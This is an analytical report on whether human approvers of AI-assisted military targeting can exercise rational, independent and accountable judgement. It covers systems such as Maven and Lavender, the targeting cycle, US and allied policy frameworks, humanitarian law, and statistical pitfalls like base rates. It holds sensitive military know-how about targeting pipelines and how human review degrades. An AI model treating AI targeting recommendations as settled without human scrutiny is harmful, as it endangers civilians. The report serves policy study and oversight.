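# Human judgement and accountability in military AI decision support under battlefield conditions

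## How AI decision support works in military targeting

Armed forces collect far more video, radar imagery and intercepted communications than their analysts can examine. Many now use artificial intelligence to sort this material, identify possible targets and suggest how to attack them, while a person makes the final decision. The United States, Israel and Ukraine have all used such software in recent wars. Governments that field it usually promise that a person will judge the output and answer for what follows. This assumes that the person reasons well under battlefield conditions, decides independently and has to account for the decision afterwards. Whether these assumptions hold depends partly on when the person enters the process and what has been done to the information by then.

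### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations which a person may accept or reject. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) sorts its possible functions into describing (flagging a vehicle in a video), predicting (forecasting where enemy troops will move) and recommending (nominating a target or a course of action). One product may do any or all of these. The systems also have uses outside targeting. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that almost any military process that turns large amounts of mixed data into repeated decisions could benefit.

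Computerised decision aids that predate the current wave of AI followed rules that programmers had written, and gave the same output for the same input. A machine-learning system derives its own rules from examples. After training on many images labelled "missile", for instance, it scores a new image by its resemblance to them. In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that such software can handle problems too complex to write down as rules, but that users find it harder to tell what an output is based on, and that it can fail in ways that no test anticipated.

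An autonomous weapon, by contrast, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher will attack the tractor, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if someone acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the safety of decision support depends on whether its users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

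Military writers describe a person's role by their position relative to a control loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless the person supervising it stops it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. The same equipment can be used in more than one of these ways. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself and the operator can at most interrupt. Whether a system supports a decision or carries one out therefore depends on its settings and orders as much as its hardware.

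*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that parts of the data company Palantir's software allow an operator to approve a target, after which the system connects sensor to weapon. That single approval puts the operator "in the loop", regardless of the quality of the judgement behind it.

### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the military process of choosing objectives, developing targets, assigning forces, striking and assessing the result. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides it into six phases, which in practice overlap and repeat.

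Targeting begins with the commander's objectives. The joint force commander, who directs all the services taking part in an operation, sets priorities, specifies what forces may do to which kinds of target, and decides which approvals to delegate. AI has so far been little used at this stage. Blanchard and Bruun consider its direct use here more an aspiration than a reality, though computer-assisted wargames may influence the objectives indirectly.

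AI has many more uses in the second phase, target development. Analysts work out how an adversary's air defences or fuel supply fit together, pick out the objects or people that matter, and open an electronic folder on each. Recognition software can find candidate objects in imagery. Other programs search for people whose behaviour patterns correlate with those of existing suspects, and rank the results. People then decide whether a candidate becomes a target. A validation board or similar body checks it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when it may fight. Protected places such as hospitals and schools go on a separate no-strike list. Intelligence agencies may also vet a candidate, but only if the commander asks, in cases with a high risk of misidentification or of mixed civilian and military use. The Joint Chiefs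 of Staff warn that vetting every candidate would strain the agencies' capacity. This limit becomes more restrictive as software produces more candidates.

In the third phase, capabilities analysis, staff match weapons to the target's weak points and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians. Trained and certified personnel normally use computer models to estimate civilian harm. AI might improve these estimates by mapping the surrounding infrastructure, and one American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps choose the munition. Under the doctrine, the estimates hold only for the conditions assumed, and where civilians are at risk the decision to strike must not come "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds set criteria, the case goes to the defence secretary or the president.

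The commander then approves, rejects or amends the planners' draft list of prioritised targets, and forces are assigned. Software can help with the assignment by comparing the available aircraft and launchers. The person who must assent before anyone acts on an AI recommendation (the approver) may be this commander or a delegate when the strike is planned. When a target turns up during the day's fighting, the approver may be someone much lower in the chain of command.

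In the fifth phase, units plan the mission in detail and carry it out. They have to find the target, fix its position, track it and confirm its identity before engaging, and AI can help them follow a moving object or alert them to an arrival. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile-phone data to notify operators when a chosen person reaches a given location. The difference between deliberate and dynamic targeting matters most in this phase. Deliberate targeting works from known targets and prepared plans, while dynamic targeting deals with fleeting opportunities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff demand the same general rigour in both, but accept that there may be less documentation on a fleeting target. In the last phase, combat assessment, analysts judge whether the strike worked and whether to repeat it, sometimes with software that detects damage in imagery.

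An autonomous weapon operates in the fifth phase, but decision support can be used at nearly every point. By the time a commander considers a strike, software may have helped to find the target, rank it, estimate the harm and choose the weapon.

### Four systems in use

The US military's Maven Smart System puts much of this on one screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Palantir-built platform merges many intelligence feeds on a map, draws yellow boxes around objects that its recognition models detect, ranks the forces that could strike them, and lets users question the data through large language models. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command was using it. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported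 that the Marines opened it to all their organisations in October.

Israel has used two systems in Gaza: Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to strike, and Lavender, which helps search large databases of suspected combatants. Press reports described them as selecting targets autonomously, but *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, published by the Israeli military (IDF, 2024), presents them as aids to intelligence analysis. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, likewise says they are used only in early intelligence gathering, before corroboration and legal review. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) argues, however, that recent conflicts show a risk of such tools taking over the selection and nomination of targets. Even if the tools are used only in the early stages, as the Israeli account holds, they affect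 which names and places later reviewers consider.

Ukraine's Delta system mainly gives its users a shared picture of the battlefield. *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes it as a tool for real-time awareness, planning and information sharing, and soldiers can open it on a phone or tablet. RBC-Ukraine reported that Delta's AI component, Avengers, recognises enemy equipment in drone video passing through the system's streaming module.

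### From sensor to approval

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a farm behind enemy lines for six hours and records a covered truck beside the barn. Recognition software compares each frame with its training images and labels the truck a probable rocket launcher. An analyst looks at the clearest still and confirms the label. A second program links the truck to a military radio signal that a listening post picked up in the area at about the same time. Because the commander has given launchers high priority, the truck moves up the target list. A third program estimates civilian deaths from building outlines and census records, and a fourth compares the weapons within range. The result goes to the approver, a major on night duty.

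| What the major sees | What has dropped out by then |
|---|---|
| A yellow box around the truck: "rocket launcher, 85%" | The frames in which a tarpaulin hid the truck's shape and the score fell to 50% |
| A note that a military radio transmitted nearby | Two other vehicles close enough to have carried the radio |
| Third place on the list of candidate targets | Dozens of detections that scored too low to appear |
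| Expected civilian deaths: one | The age of the census, and two parked cars suggesting that a displaced family has moved in |
| Recommended weapon: artillery, ready in four minutes | A second look by drone, which the software does not rank because it is not a weapon |

Everything in the left-hand column is true, but the 85% measures how closely the truck resembles the launchers in the training data. The major can read it as the probability that the truck is a launcher only if testers have checked, on similar scenes, that labels with this score are right about 85% of the time. Somebody also chose the score below which the filter discards detections. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) interprets the controversy over Lavender similarly, suggesting that its use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. The major's approval puts a person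 in the loop, but the filter can discard detections without anyone approving each one.

The ICRC is particularly concerned that several analyses are merged into one output. Different people used to identify the vehicle, interpret the signal and estimate the harm, and each step gave someone a chance to object. The major now has to answer only whether to rely on the system, which is harder than any of the questions it replaced. Suppose the recommendation is sound only if the truck is a launcher, the radio belongs to it, the house has one occupant, and the truck has not moved. If each condition independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66%, which is lower than any single figure on the screen.

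The major would not necessarily be better off without the software, since somebody always filtered the information. According to CSIS, some drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan was never watched because there were too few analysts, so the truck and the parked cars might never have come to anyone's attention. Maven also lets a user move from one sensor's data to another's without leaving the platform, so much of the information in the right-hand column could be available to the major. But the major would need a reason to look for it and the time to do so.

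### What the law asks of the approver

The major must follow three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians (unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting) or civilian property, so the major must determine whether the truck is a launcher or belongs to the farm. Proportionality forbids an attack on even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions means doing everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, including choosing a different weapon or hour, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. The second look by drone is one such precaution. All three rules are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the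 Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but the rules also bind states as customary law.

Software can supply facts for each of these judgements, but proportionality is hard to calculate because lives and military advantage have no common unit. Some forces have used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without approval from higher up. This value determines who may approve a strike, not whether the harm is excessive, since even one death may be too many if the target is an unimportant truck. Dorsey fears that commanders will use such figures in place of weighing the harm against the military advantage, and that AI will strengthen this habit by producing many estimates quickly. The law judges the major by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the same information, a test that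 assumes the major exercised some judgement.

The Protocol therefore places the duty of precaution on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC argues that only a person can weigh one value against another in the circumstances of a particular strike and answer for a violation. It does not object to commanders using computers, and their duty to assess information from all available sources may even be a reason to use good software. But because of that same duty, the ICRC considers it unlikely that a commander meets the law's requirements by relying on one system's output alone to decide that an object is a lawful target. The major would have to check the yellow box against another source.

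## The decision-maker that responsible-AI frameworks assume

To follow the ICRC's advice, the major has to notice that the evidence is thin, find a second source, and refuse the strike if the evidence does not justify it. Governments rely on a similar person in their responsible-AI frameworks, the principles, policies or commitments that set out how a state's or alliance's forces may use AI. Some of these documents are not binding, and two of the best known cover weapons but not most software that only gives advice.

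### American policy before 2026

In February 2020 the US defence secretary adopted five principles, under which the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply to all AI capabilities, including decision support. Under the "responsible" principle, personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. "Traceable" means, among other things, that the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology. "Governable" means personnel can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

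The same principles appear in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. These weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that this phrase was unchanged from the previous version and had long been central to the American position in UN talks. The Arms Control Association objected that the new version again failed to explain what "appropriate levels" were. There is a case for leaving the term open, because a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot deliberate the way planners can about a building they have watched for weeks. But an open standard also makes it hard to show that anyone has failed to meet it.

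Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator has "always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and it sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons, which can attack without an operator's assent. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since enacted a provision on the notification of waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

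The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. Maven merges data and proposes targets but fires nothing, so it seems to fall outside. But the boundary is unclear, because the Department of Defense's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows it to draw an operator's attention to potential targets and prioritize selected targets, provided that the operator decides which ones to engage. A recommendation function would come under the directive if it were part of a launcher's fire-control system, but probably not if it ran on a headquarters laptop. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which merges sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, and acknowledges that this would require a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions, but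 also considers the lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is a critical gap.

### What changed in 2026

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy that mentions neither the 2020 principles nor Directive 3000.09. In a passage on "responsible AI", the secretary, Pete Hegseth, rejected models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. He gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services and told the department's chief AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy. In remarks published in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the days of "equitable AI" were over and redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department would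 use securely and within the law.

The new definition concerns the software's output and the legality of its use, whereas the 2020 principles began with the judgement and care of personnel. Truthful output would not be enough for the major, who saw nothing false on the screen but did not know about the two parked cars. The strategy's six unclassified pages do not require anyone to review what an AI system recommends, although one of its main projects is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth also judged that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", and ordered the creation of a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The 2020 principles and the directive are departmental policy, so the board could in theory consider waiving them.

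Suppliers' restrictions had been a separate check on how the armed forces used AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic in February and March, after it refused to drop contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Once suppliers can no longer rule out particular lawful uses, more depends on the armed forces' own checks. For a single strike, this means more depends on the person who approves it and any legal adviser they can reach.

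On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the text every year. The memorandum also replaced the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. In the week the 90 days ended, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI mandate* still described the update as something to be done. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, which leaves the 2023 text as the latest public one, though it may soon be replaced.

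The standing of the 2020 principles is less certain. Hegseth has plainly disowned "equitable", but neither the strategy nor the June memorandum withdraws them by name. At least some of the Pentagon's AI guidelines still applied in the autumn, since a congressional watchdog was comparing projects with them. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reported the watchdog's finding that weapons and other projects with AI capabilities did not always adhere closely to the guidelines. The surveyed projects included target recognition.

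### Allied and international commitments

America's allies use similar language. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, puts their wording side by side. NATO's 2021 principles, revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility". British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and "context-appropriate human involvement". All of these apply to defence AI in general, including decision support.

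Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires that uses of AI be lawful, that they follow values-based principles, and that controls be proportionate to the risk. An article in The Cove welcomes the policy but argues that it does not yet specify what standard a commander must meet. The article imagines an Australian officer at 02:47 with ninety seconds to authorise a strike. An ally's model has recommended the target with a confidence of 0.94, and an ally's intelligence cell has watched it for sixteen hours. The officer asks the legal adviser whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, and the answer is not in any published Australian doctrine. In practice, according to the article, Australian commanders in a coalition follow whichever standard the partner has built into the tool.

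Two international documents are broad enough to include decision support, but neither is law. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. It asks states to train people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they understand its limits, make judgements that suit the context, and are less prone to automation bias, which means relying on automated output more than its reliability warrants. The other document is *Responsible by Design* (2025), by GC REAIM, a commission that the Dutch foreign ministry set up. *Responsible by Design* calls for armed forces and industry to build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage, and it treats "informed human decisions" as a condition of responsible use.

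A group of government experts at the United Nations has been drafting a text on lethal autonomous weapons. Its 2025 drafts called for context-appropriate human judgement and control, but the text is not law, and the group does not cover software that only advises a person. In September 2025, 42 states in the group, not including Australia, jointly advocated meaningful human control, which requires human influence over force to be informed and effective, beyond formal approval.

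| Framework | Standing in late 2026 | Covers decision support? | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI principles (2020) | Not withdrawn by name; "equitable" disowned | Yes | Judgement, care and continuing responsibility |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Latest public text; update overdue | Only as a function of a weapon | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Voluntary | Yes | Training for judgement in context |
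| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | Political commitment by allies | Yes | Judgement, care and clear responsibility |
| UK defence policy (2022 and 2024) | Current ministry policy | Yes | Appropriate oversight and involvement |
| Australian Defence AI Policy (2026) | Current department policy | Yes | Lawful use under proportionate controls |
| *Responsible by Design* (2025) | Advice to states and industry | Yes | Informed decisions |
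| UN experts' text | Draft | No | Judgement and control suited to the context |

The 2020 principles, to the extent that they remain in force, would therefore apply to an American major using Maven, but the directive that officials cite most often probably would not. The law of war applies to the major in any case.

### Three assumptions about the approver

The requirements in these documents make sense only if the approver has certain abilities and holds a certain position. None of the documents describes these explicitly, but the wording gives a fair idea of what they are.

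The approver has to be rational, meaning that they understand the output and weigh it against the law and the context. They need not be perfectly logical or free of emotion. The major would meet this standard by asking how often the software has labelled covered vehicles correctly and weighing the answer against the possible deaths in the house. Traceability presupposes someone who can understand the technology. The Department of Defense also wants interfaces that trained operators readily understand, so that they can make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets. However, a user may understand how image recognition works in general and still not know why this truck scored 85%.

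The frameworks also assume that the approver is autonomous, meaning able to reach a different view from the software's and act on it. An approver who sees only the software's summary may have no basis for another view, and one who has doubts may feel unable to act on them if a superior is waiting for the strike. The documents rarely state this assumption, but "judgment", "oversight" and "control" would be meaningless if the person could only agree. The nearest thing to an explicit power is the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. That would not help the major much, because the software is working as designed and the doubt concerns one plausible recommendation. The Cove is more direct, and ends with a reminder to officers that "You can say no."

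The January strategy may make it harder for units to set an AI system aside. Under it, the Department of War is to base future funding for AI systems mainly on measures of their use and their effect on missions. A unit that often set a system aside for good reasons would lower that system's usage figures, even though the unit was following the 2020 principles.

Finally, the approver has to be accountable, which here means that others can identify who made the decision, that this person knew, or should have known, what they were approving and how it might go wrong, and that they must explain the decision to an authority that can impose consequences. The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility on "the human operator and the chain of command", which could mean anyone from a sergeant to the president. In the farm case, the candidates include the major, the person who set the filter's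 threshold and the commander who gave launchers high priority. Making someone answer for a decision is also of little use if they could not have known how it might go wrong. The major could be easy to identify and quickly brought before an inquiry, yet have had no means of knowing that the census was old.

In the June memorandum, the White House holds commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" at every level of command, but the obligations in that clause concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. Accountability for a mistaken strike on a farm would have to come from military discipline and the law of war, as it did before AI.

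### From human review to lawful use

No framework sets out in full why a human approver should make AI-supported targeting acceptable. The reasoning behind them seems to run as follows:

1. A person reviews each recommendation before anyone acts on it.
2. This person understands the recommendation and weighs it against the law and the context.
3. This person can reach a different view and act on it.
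4. The review therefore catches the software's errors.
5. The use of force that follows is therefore lawful.
6. The reviewer is identifiable, aware and answerable.
7. Someone therefore answers for whatever still goes wrong.

American procurement rules already rely partly on this reasoning. The Department of Defense requires two rounds of senior review for most autonomous weapons, but it exempts semi-autonomous ones if an operator keeps control over target selection. The operator's judgement in effect replaces that review. If that judgement is weaker than the drafters of the rules assumed, the weapon has had less scrutiny than it needed.

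The fourth step is the weakest. A rational and independent reviewer can catch only errors that the available information reveals. The major could reason flawlessly from the screen and still approve a strike on the wrong truck, because the major never received the frames in which the score fell to 50%. Review works best when the reviewer has information that the software lacks, such as a report from a patrol. If both depend on the same image, they are likely to make the same mistake. A reviewer who only accepts or rejects recommendations also cannot correct an omission, such as a displaced family that no program flagged.

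The number of errors that get through also depends on how well people review the recommendations. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 strikes and 100 of the recommendations are wrong. Careful reviewers reject 80 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 sound ones. Of the 875 strikes that go ahead, 20 are errors, or about 2%. Hurried reviewers also reject 45 sound recommendations but only 20 wrong ones, so 935 strikes go ahead and 80 of them, almost 9%, are errors. A person approved every strike in both cases, so an audit that checked only whether there was a human in the loop would find no difference.

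Catching errors does not make a strike lawful either. Even if the truck is a launcher, the attack may be disproportionate. Conversely, a commander who took every feasible precaution and was honestly mistaken may have complied with the law. A sound review must therefore include a judgement about proportionality as well as a check on the facts.

The accountability steps could still work even if the rest failed, because an approver who signs everything is easy to identify and punish. The arrangement would then protect no one from a mistaken strike but would still provide someone to blame for it. It is doubtful whether it would be fair to blame a person who had no real chance to notice the error.

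### Duties and the ability to meet them

Defenders of the frameworks can reply that this misreads them. "Personnel will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" is an instruction, and people can issue one, such as a speed limit, without expecting everyone to obey it. The drafters evidently knew that people make mistakes, since the Department of Defense lists human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure in weapon systems, and the Political Declaration names automation bias.

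The objection is right that the wording states a duty, and a duty can be useful even when people meet it imperfectly. It gives a subordinate grounds for refusing, a trainer something to teach and a court something to apply. But a duty prevents harm only if people can carry it out. If a night guard is ordered to check every door in a building too large to get round in a night, the order still settles whom to blame for a burglary, but the owner would be unwise to cancel the alarm. Governments that cite the approver's judgement as a reason to do without other checks are in the owner's position. They are relying on what approvers will in fact do, so evidence about what people can do under battlefield conditions can weaken their case, even though it would not count against a bare command in the same way.

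The Political Declaration treats automation bias as a risk that training should reduce, but leaves open how large the effect is and how much of it training can remove. Training is the most common remedy in the frameworks. Directive 3000.09 requires the services to certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgement, and to review periodically whether operators and commanders understand a weapon's limitations "under realistic operational conditions". The White House has ordered a national-security AI curriculum that includes the capabilities and limitations of current systems.

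These clauses are worth having. A course could teach the major how to read the recognition software's scores and that tarpaulins confuse it, but it could not supply the missing frames, a second drone or more time. The directive's certification rule also applies to people who operate weapons, so it may never cover users of a separate decision-support system. What users know may go out of date quickly, because the Department of War wants to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release, and what an officer learned about one model's weak points may not be true of the next.

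Autonomous weapons already face a stricter test. Before the Pentagon fields one that needs senior review, reviewers must verify that its capabilities, interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. Neither the January strategy nor the June memorandum extends this test to decision support. The White House ordered standard methods for testing AI systems but did not mention testing how well people judge when using them. In the major's case, testers would mix known errors into realistic recommendations and count how many a trained officer rejects at night, with the usual number of cases waiting.

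## Rational judgement under uncertainty

Such a test would measure how many wrong recommendations an officer rejects, but not how well the officer reasons, because an officer who weighs good evidence carefully will sometimes approve a strike on the wrong truck, and one who rejects recommendations at random will sometimes be right. The frameworks call for judgement without explaining what makes it good. Decision theorists, psychologists and lawyers use different standards, and the major could meet some of them and not others.

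### Maximising expected value

In decision theory, a rational person estimates the probability of each outcome of each possible action, and chooses the action with the highest expected value (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Suppose the major values destroying a launcher at 1, hitting a farm truck at −4, and doing nothing at 0. Suppose, for the moment, that the house is empty and the truck really does have an 85% chance of being a launcher. The expected value of striking at once is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4, or 0.25.

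The major could also send a drone for a second look. If the drone would settle the question, but a launcher would have a 20% chance of driving off in the meantime, the expected value of waiting is 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68. Waiting remains the better choice unless the chance of losing the launcher is above about 70%. On these figures the major should send the drone, an option the software did not include because it ranked only weapons.

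The method needs a probability for every outcome and a common unit for weighing launchers against farmers' lives, and the major has neither. It still helps to work out which facts would change the decision and whether it is worth taking the time to establish them.

### Deciding well within limits

In the 1950s the American social scientist Herbert Simon objected that people lack the information and computing power to maximise anything. He proposed bounded rationality, in which people search until they find an option that is good enough. On this view, a decision is rational if the person used a procedure that suits their limits and the problem, even if a better option existed. For example, the major might follow a rule of never accepting a single-source target when there is time for a second look.

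The psychologist Gary Klein began studying fire commanders in the 1980s and found that experienced ones seldom compared options. They recognised a fire as a type they had seen before, thought of one course of action, imagined how it would go, and acted if they saw no problem. These recognition-primed decisions, as Klein called them, can be fast and good, but only if the commander's experience is a reliable guide to the present case. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that expert intuition can be trusted only where there are regular cues and people have had the chance to learn them from feedback. A fire commander soon finds out whether the floor held, but the major may never learn who was in the truck. The cues may not stay regular either, since a score of 85% may mean something different after the developers retrain the model.

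Wood and Rebera (2026) are more optimistic in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They argue that people with well-developed character and judgement can responsibly use a system whose workings they cannot see, as long as they know a necessary minimum about what it does. In their example, recognition software flags an unarmed person as a threat for reasons no user could have predicted. The user watches the video, sees that the person has no weapon, and takes no further action.

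The example works because the user has the video and people can recognise a weapon by sight. An approver given a name that software has picked from phone records has nothing comparable to check. Intuition can also draw on knowledge that the machine lacks. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computerised warning of an American missile launch was false. Petrov later explained that he had not expected a real first strike to begin with only a handful of missiles.

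### The reasonable commander

The legal standard goes back to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who was retreating through northern Norway in late 1944. Expecting Soviet forces to pursue him, he ordered his troops to clear the region of Finnmark of its people and burn their homes, but the pursuit never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on this charge. The judges accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction might not have been militarily necessary, but they felt obliged to "judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time".

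The case concerned the destruction of property, but lawyers have since applied the same idea to attacks that kill civilians. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Dorsey describes the reasonable commander standard as what a trained and competent commander would decide under similar conditions, in good faith and with the information known at the time.

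The law therefore already tolerates honest mistakes, and the major can hit the wrong truck without breaking the law. But a commander who ignores an obvious warning sign or skips a feasible check has not made reasonable use of the information, even if the mistake was honest. Whether such a mistake is also a crime is a separate question.

Commanders have always relied on reports they could not check themselves, but it is less clear when they can reasonably rely on information from a model. They can reasonably believe a reconnaissance sergeant because they know how the army trains sergeants, can ask what this one saw, and may remember how earlier reports turned out. To have similar grounds for relying on a model, a commander would need to know what kinds of scene the developers had tested it on, how often it had labelled objects correctly in similar conditions, and what information it lacked.

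It is also unclear which information counts as available. The system had stored the frames in which the truck's score fell to 50%, and the major could probably have found them in a few hours, but not in ninety seconds. If a court treated everything in the database as available, it would blame commanders for missing information that nobody could have read in time. If it counted only the summary on the screen, whoever designed the summary would in effect decide what a commander could be blamed for overlooking.

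Another problem is that the standard depends on what competent commanders normally do. If they all come to accept an 85% label without asking what the figure means, a court that looked only at common practice would find the major reasonable. The standard could also become stricter. If tests showed that a system was good at detecting civilians, a commander who had access to it but did not use it might look careless.

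### Doubts about the truck, the software and the law

The major may be unsure whether the truck is a launcher, a factual uncertainty that another sensor or a patrol could reduce. The major may also be unsure how far to trust the software. A record of how the model had performed on other covered vehicles would help a lot with that, but more footage of this truck would help only a little. Even a major who knew everything about the truck and the software might not be sure whether one civilian death is excessive for the sake of destroying one launcher, and no further measurement could resolve that doubt.

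Changing the inputs to the earlier calculations shows how much each kind of uncertainty matters. If testers found that the software's labels for covered vehicles were right only 60% of the time, the expected value of striking at once would fall from 0.25 to −1. Now suppose the 85% is correct but the major values a mistaken strike at −1 instead of −4. With the same evidence, striking at once would then have an expected value of 0.70, slightly higher than the 0.68 for waiting for the drone. An interface that shows only "85%" doesn't let the major tell which of these doubts is the serious one.

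### What "90% accurate" can hide

Suppose 10,000 men live in a district and 200 of them are fighters. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) flags 90% of the fighters and 10% of the other men.

| | Fighters | Other men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged men, or about 16%, are fighters. The supplier could still truthfully call the classifier 90% accurate, because it flags 90% of the fighters, clears 90% of the others, and is therefore right about 9,000 of the 10,000 men. These figures describe its performance on men whose status is already known. The approver needs to know how likely a flagged man is to be a fighter, which also depends on the base rate, the proportion of fighters in the population. Because there are 49 other men for every fighter,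 a 10% error rate among the others produces 980 false flags, far more than the 180 correct ones.

If half of the 10,000 men were fighters, the same classifier would flag 4,500 fighters and 500 others, so 90% of its flags would be right. Developers who test a system on equal numbers of fighters and civilians will see this better result, and an approver may assume it also holds in the district. Overall accuracy can be even more misleading. A program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate in the district, because it would be right about 9,800 of the men.

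The same ambiguity affects the best-known figure about a real system. Keating cites a report in the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Lavender made errors as much as 10% of the time. This could mean that 10% of the people Lavender flagged were not militants, or that it flagged 10% of the people who were not militants, in which case most of its flags could have been wrong. *+972* attributed the figure to a manual check of several hundred people Lavender had selected, which suggests the first reading. Even then, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 people who were not militants.

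Well-educated people often get this kind of problem wrong. In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and the most common answer was 95%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found in 1995 that people do considerably better when they see counts of people instead of percentages, although about half still answered incorrectly. The major might be less likely to misread "16 of every 100 men with this flag were fighters" than "90% accurate".

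A second source can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first source's errors. Suppose another classifier with the same error rates examines the 1,160 flagged men using different evidence. It would flag 162 of the fighters and 98 of the others, so 62% of the men flagged twice would be fighters. But if both programs use phone records, both may flag a shopkeeper because his customers include fighters, and the second flag then adds almost no information.

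The First Additional Protocol requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. It does not specify a percentage, but a 16% chance that a man is a fighter clearly leaves doubt, and it would be hard to argue that a 62% chance removes it. The flag still raises the probability from 2% to 16%, which may justify finding out more about the man but is far from enough to justify attacking him.

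### Whether numbers displace judgement

Dorsey objects that commanders may let figures replace the weighing that proportionality requires, a problem that correct arithmetic would not solve. The trend is older than AI, since armed forces already used blast-radius calculations, risk matrices and casualty cut-off values. Dorsey cites an Israeli operator who told *+972* that forces in Gaza could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the previous year or two, and kill 20 civilians in doing so, without special permission. The operator said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist."

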